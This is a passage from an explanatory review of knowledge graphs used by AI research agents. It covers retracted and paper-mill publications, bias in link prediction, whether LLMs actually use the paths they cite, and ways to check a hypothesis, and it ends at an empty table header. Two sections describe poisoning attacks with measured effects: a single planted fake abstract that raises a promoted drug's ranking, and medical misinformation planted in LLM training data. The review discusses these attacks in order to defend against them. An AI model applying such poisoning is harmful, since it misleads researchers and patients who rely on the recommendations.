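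Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, the gap is 0.56 if papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful and about 36% of studies replicate. Chauhan estimates gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and intends all three figures only as orders of magnitude.

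Part of the gap comes from unpublished failed experiments, which are a particular problem for an agent that looks for untested connections. Suppose three laboratories have tried orbic acid on bacterial films, seen no effect and published nothing. The graph then has no link between the acid and the films, and a search will return the pair as a new idea. Chauhan proposes public databases of null results. A laboratory can also add its own failures to its graph and ask specialists whether they know of others.

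### Retracted papers that stay in use

Journals retract papers to tell readers not to rely on them, but many readers never find out. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, studied 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate genes. In a sample of 478 later citations of these papers, only 19 mentioned the retraction. In October 2021, two curated databases also included retracted papers without marking them as retracted. These made up 251 of the 19,281 papers in HMDD, which links microRNAs to diseases, and 116 of the 8,660 in miRTarBase, which links microRNAs to genes.

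Automatically built graphs can also contain links drawn from retracted papers. *Predatory Medicine* (2022) reports that a search of SemMedDB for "Retracted:" returned 398 links. The real number was probably higher, because the search only found links whose stored text included that word, and PubMed contained 8,289 retracted papers. Since the National Library of Medicine no longer maintains SemMedDB, anyone who imports it has to look up newer retractions separately.

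Whether a builder can tell that a paper has been retracted depends heavily on where the paper comes from. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* (2021) compared how literature databases label retracted articles. PubMed labelled all 150 articles in the test, Scopus labelled half of the 146 it held, and the nursing database CINAHL labelled none of its 23. The article files often aren't marked either. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (2023) cites a study in which only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine carried a watermark.

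An agent can't rely on its language model to identify retracted papers from memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three LLMs without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models failed to identify 82% to 88% of them as retracted. When they did recognise a retraction and explained it in detail, the explanation was usually wrong. They falsely claimed that other papers had been retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 answers.

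The training data may be part of the reason. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection used to train LLMs, and estimated that for 79% of them, the collection contains no mention of the retraction. Gracia used an AI model to do the reading for this study, and Gracia's company develops tools for the same problem, so the figures need an independent check.

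Withdrawing a link from a graph is easy, but the agent's LLM may still repeat the claim. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMO-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats invalidated science. Stating the retraction in the prompt may help. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. The label made this an easy test, and the test didn't use scientific papers, but it suggests that a capable model will use such dates and labels if the graph supplies them.

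*The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean-up of Reactome, a hand-curated database of reactions in human cells. Scripts compared Reactome's references with PubMed's labels and with Retraction Watch, a public database of retractions, and found 62 retracted papers among 39,806 references. Curators reviewed the 90 reactions affected, revised 66, removed 18 and left 6 unchanged. Automatic deletion would have lost the 72 reactions that the curators kept.

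Software should therefore withdraw the paper's support at once and leave the final decision to a person:

1. Compare every source with PubMed and Retraction Watch each night, and again before a plan runs.
2. Remove the retracted paper from the evidence for its links.
3. Suspend any link that has no other source, so that searches skip it.
4. Ask a curator to revise, restore or reject the link.
5. Find the hypotheses and plans that used the link, and warn the people responsible for them.

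A rejected link should stay in the database, marked as rejected. *The Confidence Information Ontology* (2015), which proposes standard terms for confidence in database entries, explains that if a curator deletes an entry without trace, someone who later comes across the source paper may conclude that nobody has entered it yet. Extraction software could make the same mistake every time it runs.

The reason for the retraction also matters. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised finding may well be true, but the copy adds no evidence for it.

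### Fabricated papers

Paper mills are businesses that sell fake or worthless research papers to people who need publications. A retraction check misses most of these papers. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (2025) estimates that paper mills produced 107,800 fake biomedical articles in 2023, or 5.8% of the total. That is 19 times the number of biomedical retractions that year.

Cancer research may be worse affected. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The classifier flagged 261,245 of the 2.6 million cancer papers they screened, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose over time in the most cited tenth of journals, so a laboratory can't avoid the problem by using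 only prestigious journals.

A flag means a paper resembles known fakes. The classifier was 91% accurate. If it wrongly flagged just 3% of genuine papers, more than 70,000 flags would be false. Many of the genuine examples came from elite journals and Nordic countries, so the classifier may also have learned to flag ordinary papers from elsewhere. The researchers tried to limit this bias by including Chinese and Taiwanese papers among the genuine examples.

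Scientific fraud seems to be growing quickly. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, traced networks of authors, editors and brokers who get fraudulent papers into journals. They estimate that the number of such papers doubles every 1.5 years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Organized Fraud Is Eroding the Foundations of Science*. At the journal PLOS ONE, 45 suspicious editors handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of those later retracted. When a case like this becomes public, other papers from the same source are easier to find if the graph records each paper's journal and, where possible, its editor.

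Better extraction won't catch fake papers, because a fake paper can state its claims clearly. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 88% of the retracted papers dealt with a single microRNA and about 70% concerned cancer. A paper about one molecule and one disease is easy to turn into a link in a knowledge graph. Signs of fraud include reused images, DNA sequences that don't match the gene named in the text, and odd substitutes for standard scientific terms. A flag from a classifier is a good reason to look for these signs before using the link, but deleting every flagged paper would also remove many honest papers.

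### Papers planted to change a recommendation

Someone promoting a particular drug would have a reason to manipulate a knowledge graph's recommendations, while a paper mill, which sells publications, probably doesn't care about them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this threat in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* with a system called Scorpius. They built a graph from 3.8 million medical papers and ranked drugs by their apparent relevance to a disease. Adding one fake abstract moved the promoted drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs.

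One defence, a strict filter for suspicious links, greatly reduced the effect but also removed many real links, which made the graph less useful. Another, a detector based on GPT-4, could not reliably distinguish fake papers from real ones. A graph of peer-reviewed papers was harder to manipulate than one of the same size built from preprints (papers posted before peer review). Larger graphs with more types of node were also more resistant, though even the most complex one remained vulnerable when the filter was lenient.

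These experiments measured changes in a ranking and didn't test an agent that reads the sources. Reading the source wouldn't help much, because a planted abstract does support its link. It would be safer to require evidence from a second, independent laboratory before a plan can rely on a link. This would stop a single planted paper, though not a coordinated group of them. If the rule applies only to experiments, the agent can still search recent discoveries that have one source, and an expert can decide whether to confirm them first.

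In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) later simulated an attack that planted text in The Pile, a dataset for training LLMs. Replacing 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. A check against a biomedical knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A graph can therefore protect an LLM from planted text, provided that nobody has also planted links in the graph.

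*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) reports a "near-total absence" of formal benchmarks for data poisoning in scientific fields, so few laboratories will be able to look up how well a product resists such attacks.

### Weighing the evidence for a link

The number of papers behind a link is easy to count and often misleading. In the catheter example, suppose that a search for evidence on "signal S *triggers* film formation" finds these six papers:

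| Paper | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper 3 | Laboratory 1's experiment on glass | Signal S triggers the film |
| Papers 6, 7, 8 and 9 | New analyses of Laboratory 1's data | Signal S triggers the film |
| Paper 10 | Laboratory 2's experiment on catheter tubing | No effect |

Suppose also that an experiment of this kind gives a positive result 80% of the time if the link is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each positive result then multiplies the odds that the link is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Starting from even odds, someone who treats all six papers as independent will calculate

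4⁵ × 1/4 = 256

or 256 to 1 in favour, a probability above 99%. But the first five papers share one dataset and count as one source. The correct calculation is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which leaves the odds even.

The four new analyses make a statistical mistake in Paper 3 less likely, but they can't correct a mistake in the experiment. If Laboratory 1 used contaminated bacteria, all five papers are wrong. If a journal retracts Paper 3 for that reason, the other four lose their support even though no journal has retracted them. The provenance of a link should therefore identify the dataset as well as the paper. This matters more as paper mills run standard analyses on public databases, a practice described in the 2026 opinion piece *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*.

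Several datasets from one laboratory are better than one, but they may share bacteria, reagents and habits. Ragueneau and colleagues say that Reactome relies on two or more independent sources for a reaction whenever possible.

The best type of study depends on the relation. A test with purified enzyme is good evidence that orbic acid inhibits enzyme E, but weak evidence that the acid keeps catheters clean. The hospital would eventually need a randomised trial to show that. A single quality score for each paper would hide this difference, so the graph should store the type of study and let the agent compare it with the claim the plan depends on.

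The knowledge graph should record conflicting results together, with the conditions of each. Laboratories 1 and 2 may both be right if the signal works on glass but not on plastic. An agent given both results can propose a direct comparison, but it would have no reason to suspect this explanation if it were given only "50% likely". Paper 10 is also more relevant to the hospital because it used catheter tubing.

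A paper's publication date shows how long other researchers have had to find problems in it. Half of the retractions that Zhu and colleagues could date came more than 22 months after publication, and a quarter came after more than 39 months. A clean retraction check is therefore only weak evidence that a paper published last month is sound. Later work may also have superseded an old paper. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control drains a limited supply of it. An agent that retrieves only the early papers will find consistently positive results and miss the large 2016 study that failed to reproduce the effect.

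Checking whether a paper cites retracted work is also useful. In the microRNA study, journals later retracted 12 of 414 articles that had cited retracted work, compared with 36 of 7,954 control articles. The citations may not have caused the later retractions, since paper mills often cite their own papers, but they are a warning sign that is easy to check.

### Hand-curated and automatically built graphs

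Knowledge graphs range from hand-curated ones, in which experts choose the sources and enter the facts, to automatic ones, in which software does both. Reactome is near the hand-curated end, and the Large Knowledge Model, a system from September 2026, is near the automatic end.

In *Large Knowledge Model*, an LLM called DeepSeek-V4-Flash processes the full text of each paper. It first identifies the question, conclusions and open problems, then reconstructs the argument for each conclusion and rewrites each claim as a sentence that makes sense outside the paper. The system gives claims with exactly the same wording and parameters one shared identity, which lists every paper they came from. It keeps similar claims separate but groups them so that an agent can find them together. It adds new papers one at a time, without a rebuild.

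| | Reactome | Large Knowledge Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 16,002 reactions in human cells | About 1.4 billion claims across the major sciences |
| Delay | 1,199 more reactions in two years | New papers become searchable after processing |
| Cost | Expert time for every entry | Computing time for every paper |
| Trust | Curators choose sources and outside experts review entries | Software extracts claims, and experts reviewed the suspected errors in a sample of 100 papers |

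The first argument for scale is coverage. At its recent pace, Reactome would need about 27 years to double in size, and Ragueneau and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only a fraction of human molecular physiology. Reactome also records the current expert consensus from as few authoritative papers as possible. That makes it a good reference, but an agent looking for a connection that experts have missed will often need the papers that curators left out.

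A large collection can also contain more of the evidence against a claim. The Large Knowledge Model sorts evidence into supporting, opposing, conditional and insufficient results, with a further category for studies whose methods differ. This is close to what is needed to handle the conflict between Laboratories 1 and 2. In tests, the system retrieved more of the known contradicting evidence than a standard search tool did, but its makers haven't yet directly evaluated whether it sorts the evidence correctly.

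The case for curation is that many of the 1.4 billion traceable claims could still be false. The Large Knowledge Model covers all of the preprint server bioRxiv, and Yang and colleagues found that a graph built from bioRxiv was easier to manipulate than one built from peer-reviewed papers. The model's makers explain how it adds papers, but not how it would remove retracted ones. It also stores paraphrases as separate claims, so an agent that counts claims can overestimate the evidence for a finding.

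Curators also make mistakes, and they can't detect well-made fabrications. About 1.3% of the papers in the two microRNA databases were retracted, compared with 0.16% of Reactome's references. Ragueneau and colleagues suggest that Reactome's rate may be low because it selects its sources carefully and prefers independent evidence. The difference may also be due to the field, because microRNA research has had unusually many retractions.

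A laboratory can have an agent search a large, automatically built graph for ideas, then have a specialist curate only the links that a plan uses. The orbic acid path has three such links, so the specialist could check for retractions, trace the datasets and search for contrary results in an afternoon.

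## Checking the reasoning from links to hypothesis

An agent can derive a false hypothesis from a path whose links are all true. The path shows only that recorded relations connect two things. Whether changing one thing would change the other depends on what the relations mean and the conditions under which researchers observed them.

### How true links lead to a false hypothesis

Some relations can't be chained to support a hypothesis. *A knowledge graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia* (Sankar, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) looks for existing drugs that might treat aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the immune system destroys stem cells in the bone marrow. Doctors already treat the disease with cyclosporine, so the researchers searched SemMedDB for substances linked to cyclosporine by "coexists with", "compared with" or "stimulates".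 None of these relations implies that the linked substance treats the same diseases as cyclosporine. For example, a trial may compare cyclosporine with another drug and find the other drug ineffective.

The search led to TPA, which the results section presents as a new candidate treatment for the disease. TPA promotes tumours, and in the discussion the researchers reject it as a treatment and keep it only as a clue to the mechanism. The same search found ionomycin, which raises calcium levels in immune cells and so activates the enzyme calcineurin. Cyclosporine works by blocking calcineurin, so ionomycin should have the opposite effect.

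A plausible explanation is easy to find for a bad path, and an LLM can write one for almost any path. One of the genes linked to aplastic anaemia in this study was "TPO". Sankar and colleagues took it to mean thyroid peroxidase, an enzyme that helps make thyroid hormone, and supported the link with reports that antithyroid drugs can cause the disease. But in papers on aplastic anaemia, TPO usually means thrombopoietin, a hormone that stimulates platelet production. The explanation may therefore support a link that no paper reported.

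Some properties of a component don't carry over to the material that contains it. Stewart and colleagues illustrate their path search with a route from "polymer" to "extreme thermal resistance". Suppose such a route runs through alumina, a ceramic. Polyurethane can contain alumina, and alumina withstands 1,500°C, but polyurethane tubing that contains alumina will still fail at the far lower temperature where polyurethane breaks down.

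These pairs of links show what an agent can and can't conclude:

| First link | Second link | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme E | Enzyme E *produces* signal S | Less signal, unless something else also produces it |
| Drug A *compared with* drug B | Drug B *treats* a disease | Nothing about whether drug A treats it |
| Polyurethane *contains* alumina | Alumina *withstands* 1,500°C | Nothing about the heat limit of the polyurethane |
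| Signal S *associated with* film formation | Film formation *blocks* tubing | Signal S may accompany blockages without causing them |

For relations that do chain, multiplying their signs gives the direction of the effect. "Inhibits" counts as −1, and "produces" and "triggers" count as +1, so the path from orbic acid to film formation gives (−1) × (+1) × (+1) = −1, or less film. The signs don't show the size of the effect. If a fifth of the normal enzyme activity produces all the signal the film needs, an acid that halves the activity won't reduce film formation.

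A path can also combine results from different species or doses. Enzyme E might produce the signal in one bacterium, while the signal triggers film formation in another that has no enzyme E. Or the acid might inhibit the enzyme only at a dose that would harm the patient. Short names hide these differences. Reder, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-retrieval based scientific knowledge grounding*, point out that scientists may write "yeast" when they mean only *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. They used GPT-4o to find 123 terms in hypotheses from 15 yeast papers and match them to standard vocabularies. An agent could label its own hypotheses this way, but it could detect a mismatch only if the links in the graph also had species labels.

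Finally, an agent may mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose Paper 3 had only found more of signal S in thick films than in thin ones. The signal might thicken the film, or crowded bacteria might release more of the signal. If only the second is true, reducing the signal would not change the film.

### How errors add up along a path

If each link is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, a path of *n* links is fully correct with probability *p*^*n*. At SemRep's precision of 0.73, a three-link path has a 0.73³ = 39% chance of being fully correct. At the 0.966 measured for drug leaflets, the chance is 90%. With ten links, these probabilities fall to 4% and 71%.

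Errors are often not independent, because links from the same paper, or links that depend on the same ambiguous abbreviation, tend to be right or wrong together. If all three links were always right or wrong together, 73% of the paths would be correct. If no path had more than one wrong link, only 1 − 3 × 0.27 = 19% would be correct. For the leaflets, the same limits are about 97% and 90%, so the independence assumption matters much less when the links are more accurate.

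The 39% is the probability that the path is correct, not that the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis can be true by luck or for some other reason even if the path is wrong, and three correct links can still lead to a false hypothesis. If only half of the fully correct paths support their hypotheses, then even when each link has a 0.966 probability of being correct, only about 45% of paths will be correct and support their hypotheses.

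A second path helps if it uses different links. With two independent three-link paths, where each link has a 0.73 probability of being correct, the probability that at least one path is fully correct is 1 − (1 − 0.39)² = 63%. If both paths start with "orbic acid inhibits enzyme E", that probability is 57%, and it can't exceed 73% however many such paths the agent finds.

### Why a search for surprises favours errors

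The calculation above also assumes that the agent picks links without regard to whether they are true. But an agent looks for new ideas in links between distant fields, and false links such as "diabetes *has method* mammography" often connect such fields. True links do so less often, because most findings are about things that the same researchers study.

Suppose that 3% of the 10,000 links in a graph are false, and that 20% of the false links but only 1% of the true ones bridge distant fields:

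| | Links | Bridging links |
|---|---|---|
| False | 300 | 60 |
| True | 9,700 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 157 |

Of the 157 bridging links, 60 (38%) are false. A path with one bridging link and two others has about a 59% chance of being fully correct. Applying the overall error rate of 3% to all three links would give 91%.

These figures are invented, but designers do reward surprise. *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) contains 1,529 queries for testing whether LLMs can find unexpected connections between drugs and diseases. Sankar and colleagues ranked their drugs with the score

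0.30 *F* + 0.30 *D* + 0.40 *B*

where *F* is the number of links from the literature, *D* is the number of links in the whole network, and *B* measures how often the drug lies on the shortest paths between other nodes (each on a standardised scale). They gave *B* the largest weight to find less obvious candidates. But a single false link to a distant field can greatly increase *B* for an obscure drug, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the drug "treats" or "stimulates" anything. The ranking stayed the same under four other weightings, which is weak evidence because only four drugs had enough data to rank.

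It is better to check bridging links before using them than to avoid them, which would defeat the purpose of the search. At a minute each, a reviewer could read the source passages for all 157 links in under three hours. Removing the 60 false ones would make the agent's most original ideas much more reliable.

### The bias towards well-studied nodes

Some agents suggest or rank hypotheses using algorithms that predict missing links. To test such an algorithm, researchers usually hide some of a graph's links and have the algorithm score each hidden link and an equal number of unconnected pairs of nodes. The result is an AUC, the probability that a hidden link gets a higher score than an unconnected pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect algorithm gives 1.

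Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, found that an algorithm can do well on this test by favouring nodes with many links. Their baseline multiplies the two nodes' link counts and ignores everything else about the graph. Its average AUC across 90 graphs was 0.83, which placed it 13th among 26 methods, some of them far more sophisticated.

The baseline does well because of how researchers choose the test pairs. A node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be part of a randomly chosen link as a node with one. The unconnected pairs, however, come from a list in which each node appears once, so most of them join obscure nodes. Suppose the logarithm of the number of links follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and popular nodes have no special tendency to connect to each other. The formula that Aiyappa and colleagues derive then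 simplifies to

AUC = Φ(*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all nodes are equally popular, *σ* is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. If *σ* is 1, the baseline scores 0.84.

When the researchers chose unconnected pairs with the same preference for popular nodes, the baseline's AUC fell to 0.54, the lowest of the 26. Other rankings also changed, with one graph neural network rising from 14th to second. A laboratory that chose its algorithm by the usual test could therefore easily have picked a worse one.

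*The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024) estimates how likely a link is from popularity alone by shuffling the graph. The software takes two links, such as a–b and c–d, and swaps their ends to make a–d and c–b. After many swaps, each node has the same number of links as before but mostly different partners. The estimated probability of a link is the share of shuffled graphs that contain it. This baseline had an AUC above 0.9 on 14 of 20 biomedical networks with 30% of their links hidden.

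They then calculated the baseline from a literature-based network of protein interactions and used it to predict the interactions found in systematic laboratory screens. The AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Scientists record many interactions for well-studied proteins partly because they look for interactions there, so an algorithm that learns which proteins are well studied may predict what scientists will publish next instead of how cells work.

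For a quick check on one predicted link, Zietz and colleagues give an approximation of its probability from popularity alone:

*P* = *uv* / √((*uv*)² + (*m* − *u* − *v* + 1)²)

Here *m* is the number of links of that type in the network, and *u* and *v* are the numbers of those links that the two nodes have. In a network of 10,000 "treats" links, a drug with 100 links and a disease with 50 have a 45% probability of being linked. The probability is 0.06% for a drug with two links and a disease with three. If an agent presents the first pair as a discovery, the prediction mostly reflects how many links the drug and disease already have.

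Drug research has the same imbalance. In *KG-bench*, a 2026 benchmark for finding new uses for drugs, nodes in true drug–disease pairs averaged 58.2 links, compared with 14.7 for nodes in the other pairs. A graph neural network given no information about the drugs and diseases themselves still reached an AUC of 0.82 by using this difference.

There is also evidence that popularity doesn't explain everything. In *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026) shuffled the links between drugs and the diseases they treat, keeping the number of links for each node the same, and retrained their models. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on. The score of RESCAL, the best of the simpler models, fell from 0.27 to 0.02. If popularity had been enough, the score would have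 stayed about the same.

These findings probably differ because the tasks differ in difficulty. Popularity is a good guide for telling a real link from a random pair, but a poor one for finding the right disease among all the candidates. Brière and colleagues also tested their models on 829 treatments from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, and the scores dropped substantially. Many new drug uses would be for diseases like these, which have few known treatments to learn from.

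One remedy is to give less weight to popular nodes. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) scores paths by how informative their nodes are, so a node with few links counts for more. It also groups similar concepts before counting, because researchers may have split one well-studied concept into many nodes. But giving less weight to popular nodes moves the search towards nodes with little evidence, where one extraction error can create a whole path. A laboratory that does this should check more of the links by hand.

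### Whether the LLM uses the path or its memory

An agent may cite a path but take its hypothesis from what the LLM learned in training. To check for this, researchers change the links in the prompt and see whether the hypothesis changes.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave LLMs 125 questions, each with 50 links from the public knowledge graph Wikidata. The links included the path to the answer and other facts about the subject. Replacing all the links off the path with facts about something else changed the F1 score by only 0.003. Replacing all 50 links, including the path, with links for a different question had a large effect:

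| Instruction to the LLM | F1 with the right links | F1 with the wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the facts provided | 0.579 | 0.005 |
| Use the facts and your own knowledge | 0.627 | 0.231 |

The models evidently used the path, since the score fell so far without it. The correct answers that remained under the looser instruction came from memory. With the wrong links, F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could already answer without the graph and 0.006 on the others. The models also didn't warn that the links were wrong. An agent working on a new hypothesis can't fall back on its memory if the graph is wrong, because nobody knows the answer yet.

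Canedo's wrong links were about unrelated subjects. A false link in a real graph is usually about the right subject and may contradict what the LLM has learned. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They stated a causal link in the prompt and asked a yes-or-no question that also required the model's own knowledge:

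- When the link agreed with what the models had learned, accuracy was at least 90%.
- When the link was new, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. In one example, excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, and the question was whether the rain improves his health.
- When the link contradicted the models' knowledge, accuracy was close to 50%, the same as guessing. Here the prompt might state that rain makes deserts expand and ask whether it promotes the growth of cacti.

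Training GPT-4o on 160 similar examples raised its accuracy on new links to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions. This is a serious weakness for a research agent, because a finding that contradicts the accepted view may be the most important one in the graph. The same weakness could protect the agent from some false links, but the models alternated between using their own knowledge and following the prompt, so a laboratory couldn't rely on that protection.

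LLMs do much better when the graph contains the whole answer and nothing they learned in training contradicts it. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) built a graph of invented drugs and diseases. Four LLMs answered 21% to 23% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the graph, about what guessing would give, and 99% to 100% with it. On medical exam questions, a public biomedical graph changed their accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, presumably because the models already knew the useful facts. The questions about invented drugs required little more than looking up a fact. Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph software.

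Testing models on recent discoveries rules out memory less reliably than testing them on invented ones. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also asked about 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. Without the graph, the models still chose the right drug about 84% of the time, largely from its name. For example, a name ending in "-penem" indicates a type of antibiotic. An LLM might similarly guess that an acid kills bacteria without using the path.

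An LLM may reason less well about "compound X17" than about aspirin, even when both appear in the same path. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in documents with invented ones, and performance fell even on some questions whose answers had not changed. A fair test therefore has to use the invented names both before and after changing a link.

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, and newer models may handle contradictions better. The experiments don't show how often an agent that writes a long research proposal ignores its graph. A laboratory can test this for its own agent by changing a link in the graph and running the agent again.

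### Logic programs and LLMs

A logic program derives conclusions from facts by using rules that people have written. A rule for the catheter example could be:

*If A inhibits B, and B produces C, and both results hold in the same species, then A reduces C.*

The program can list the facts and rules behind every conclusion. If a curator deletes "enzyme E produces signal S", the conclusion disappears unless other facts support it, because the program stores nothing from other papers. With sensible rules, it would never conclude that a drug treats a disease just because someone compared it with a drug that does. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's tests, a simple program that looked up the answers without an LLM scored 100% on both familiar and invented facts.

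The program can only reason about what its facts and rules represent, which is why the robot scientist Adam never considered the other explanation for its glutaminase result. The rule above is also wrong if a second enzyme produces the signal. A programmer could add "and nothing else produces C", but many logic programs treat any fact they can't prove as false. If the graph contains no second enzyme, such a program will conclude that none exists, even if nobody has looked for one. Belova and colleagues add that symbolic systems have trouble with ambiguity and that the number of combinations can become unmanageable in a large graph.

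An LLM can consider conditions that nobody has written a rule for. Given the source passage, it may point out that a test on a purified enzyme shows little about living cells, or that "may inhibit" is a guess. It can also work with a graph whose relations are too vague for a logic program. But it may give a different answer if asked again, and the links it cites may not be the ones it used. When Canedo added irrelevant links, the models cited them slightly more often, while their answers stayed just as accurate.

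Some designs combine the two approaches. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that looks for reasons a drug might treat a disease. The graph limits each step to permitted links, so the LLM that compares the possible next steps can't invent links. A search program tries many paths and returns more often to the promising ones. The system could still join links that are each true but don't together support a conclusion, unless its constraints exclude those combinations.

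For most laboratories, it is probably best to let an LLM propose hypotheses and use a small set of rules to reject bad ones. A graph with 12 types of relation, like MedKGent, has only 12 × 12 = 144 ordered pairs of them. A specialist could decide in a day or two which pairs can be chained and what each chain implies. The rules would catch crude mistakes, and the LLM could look for missing conditions, which a person would then check.

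### Checking one hypothesis

The following procedure takes a specialist a few hours for a short path.

**1. Restate each hop with its source and conditions.** For orbic acid, the result might look like this:

| Hop | Source | Organism | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme E | Paper 1 | None (purified enzyme) | 200 micromolar, test tube |
| Enzyme E *produces* signal S | Paper 2 | The catheter bacterium | Living cells in broth |
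| Signal S *triggers* film formation | Paper 3 | A related bacterium | Living cells on glass |

Each difference between the rows is an assumption. The hypothesis requires that the acid enters living cells, that the signal works in the catheter bacterium, and that it works on plastic as well as on glass. The specialist should either find a source for each assumption or make sure the experiment tests it.

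**2. Search for contrary evidence.** The search should cover the whole hypothesis as well as its links. A paper may report that the bacterium forms films without signal S, or that a different enzyme also produces the signal. The graph may be missing such papers, so the search should extend beyond it. If an LLM does the search, it should start in a new session and look only for reasons the hypothesis might be false, so that it doesn't build on the proposal it has just written.

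**3. Alter one link and run the agent again.** The change has to be one that should alter the conclusion. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tests this automatically on logic puzzles. Its software changes one link, then searches the graph to confirm that the correct answer is now different. It produced 405 altered puzzles from a set of 500. For orbic acid, the specialist could first confirm that no other path leads to film formation, then give the agent three versions of the graph:

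- the original
- one without "enzyme E produces signal S"
- one with that link reversed, so that signal S produces enzyme E

All three should use the same invented names. The reversed version is a particularly good test because it contains the same words as the original, so an agent that only associates words will probably give the same answer to both.

The prompt must also stay the same with and without the graph. Canedo found that adding a graph seemed to make answers worse on questions needing three or four hops, but later had to retract the finding because the prompt with the graph had forbidden the models to use their own knowledge, while the prompt without it had allowed them to. When both used the same strict prompt, the graph raised F1 from 0.044 to 0.311 on three-hop questions.

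Because an LLM's answers vary, each version of the graph needs about ten runs. If the agent predicts a thinner film in nine of ten runs with the original graph and in nine of ten without the link, the path is not the reason for its prediction. The hypothesis could still be true, but it has no known source, and the specialist should look for one before going further.

**4. Comparing the hypothesis with others from random paths.** The shuffling method of Zietz and colleagues can supply the random paths, since it keeps each node's number of connections but changes which nodes it connects to. The agent writes a one-sentence hypothesis from each of 19 random paths of the same length. A specialist who doesn't know which is which then ranks all 20. The real hypothesis has only a 5% chance of coming first by luck. If it ends up in the middle, the path has probably added little beyond the LLM's ability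 to make any connection sound reasonable. Coming first is weaker evidence than the 5% figure suggests, because some random paths will be absurd and easy for a specialist to reject.

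## Turning a hypothesis into an experiment that tests it

To test the hypothesis that orbic acid reduces film on catheter tubing, the agent has to choose the doses, comparisons, measurements and number of repeats, and describe each step precisely enough for a technician or a robot to follow. A badly designed experiment is hard to notice because it still produces numbers.

A group at Chalmers University of Technology derived hypotheses from stored facts, tested them in the laboratory, and published both the failures and the successes.

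### The Chalmers yeast study

Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe a system that works in these steps:

1. The researchers collected about 60,000 relations about yeast from curated databases, such as which mutants grow poorly in lithium.
2. Pattern-mining software derived 735 logic programs from them. Each one is a rule that describes a group of mutants, for example "cells with decreased resistance to 0.1 molar lithium chloride".
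3. A regression compared these rules with amino acid levels in 4,678 mutants, each lacking one gene. This gave 1,933 hypotheses, such as that low arginine goes with poor resistance to lithium.
4. For each amino acid, the software selected the hypothesis with the highest weight. As a negative control, it chose another amino acid for which the regression had found no link.
5. One LLM agent explained the hypothesis and drafted several plans, and a second agent picked the best.
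6. A person assessed the chosen plan for safety.
7. A third agent converted the plan into a machine-readable protocol. If the protocol failed a check against the hypothesis and the original instructions, the agent regenerated it up to three times.
8. Robots grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth. A mass spectrometer then measured the substances inside the cells.

The LLMs' task was narrow because the hypotheses came from logic and statistics, and the experiments all had the same form, in which yeast received a harmful substance (the stressor), a supplement, or both. The table shows the results. Its entries for hypotheses 3 and 4 follow the study's text, which disagrees with the study's printed table.

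| | Supplement and stressor | Level of the supplement in the cells | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific to the supplement? |
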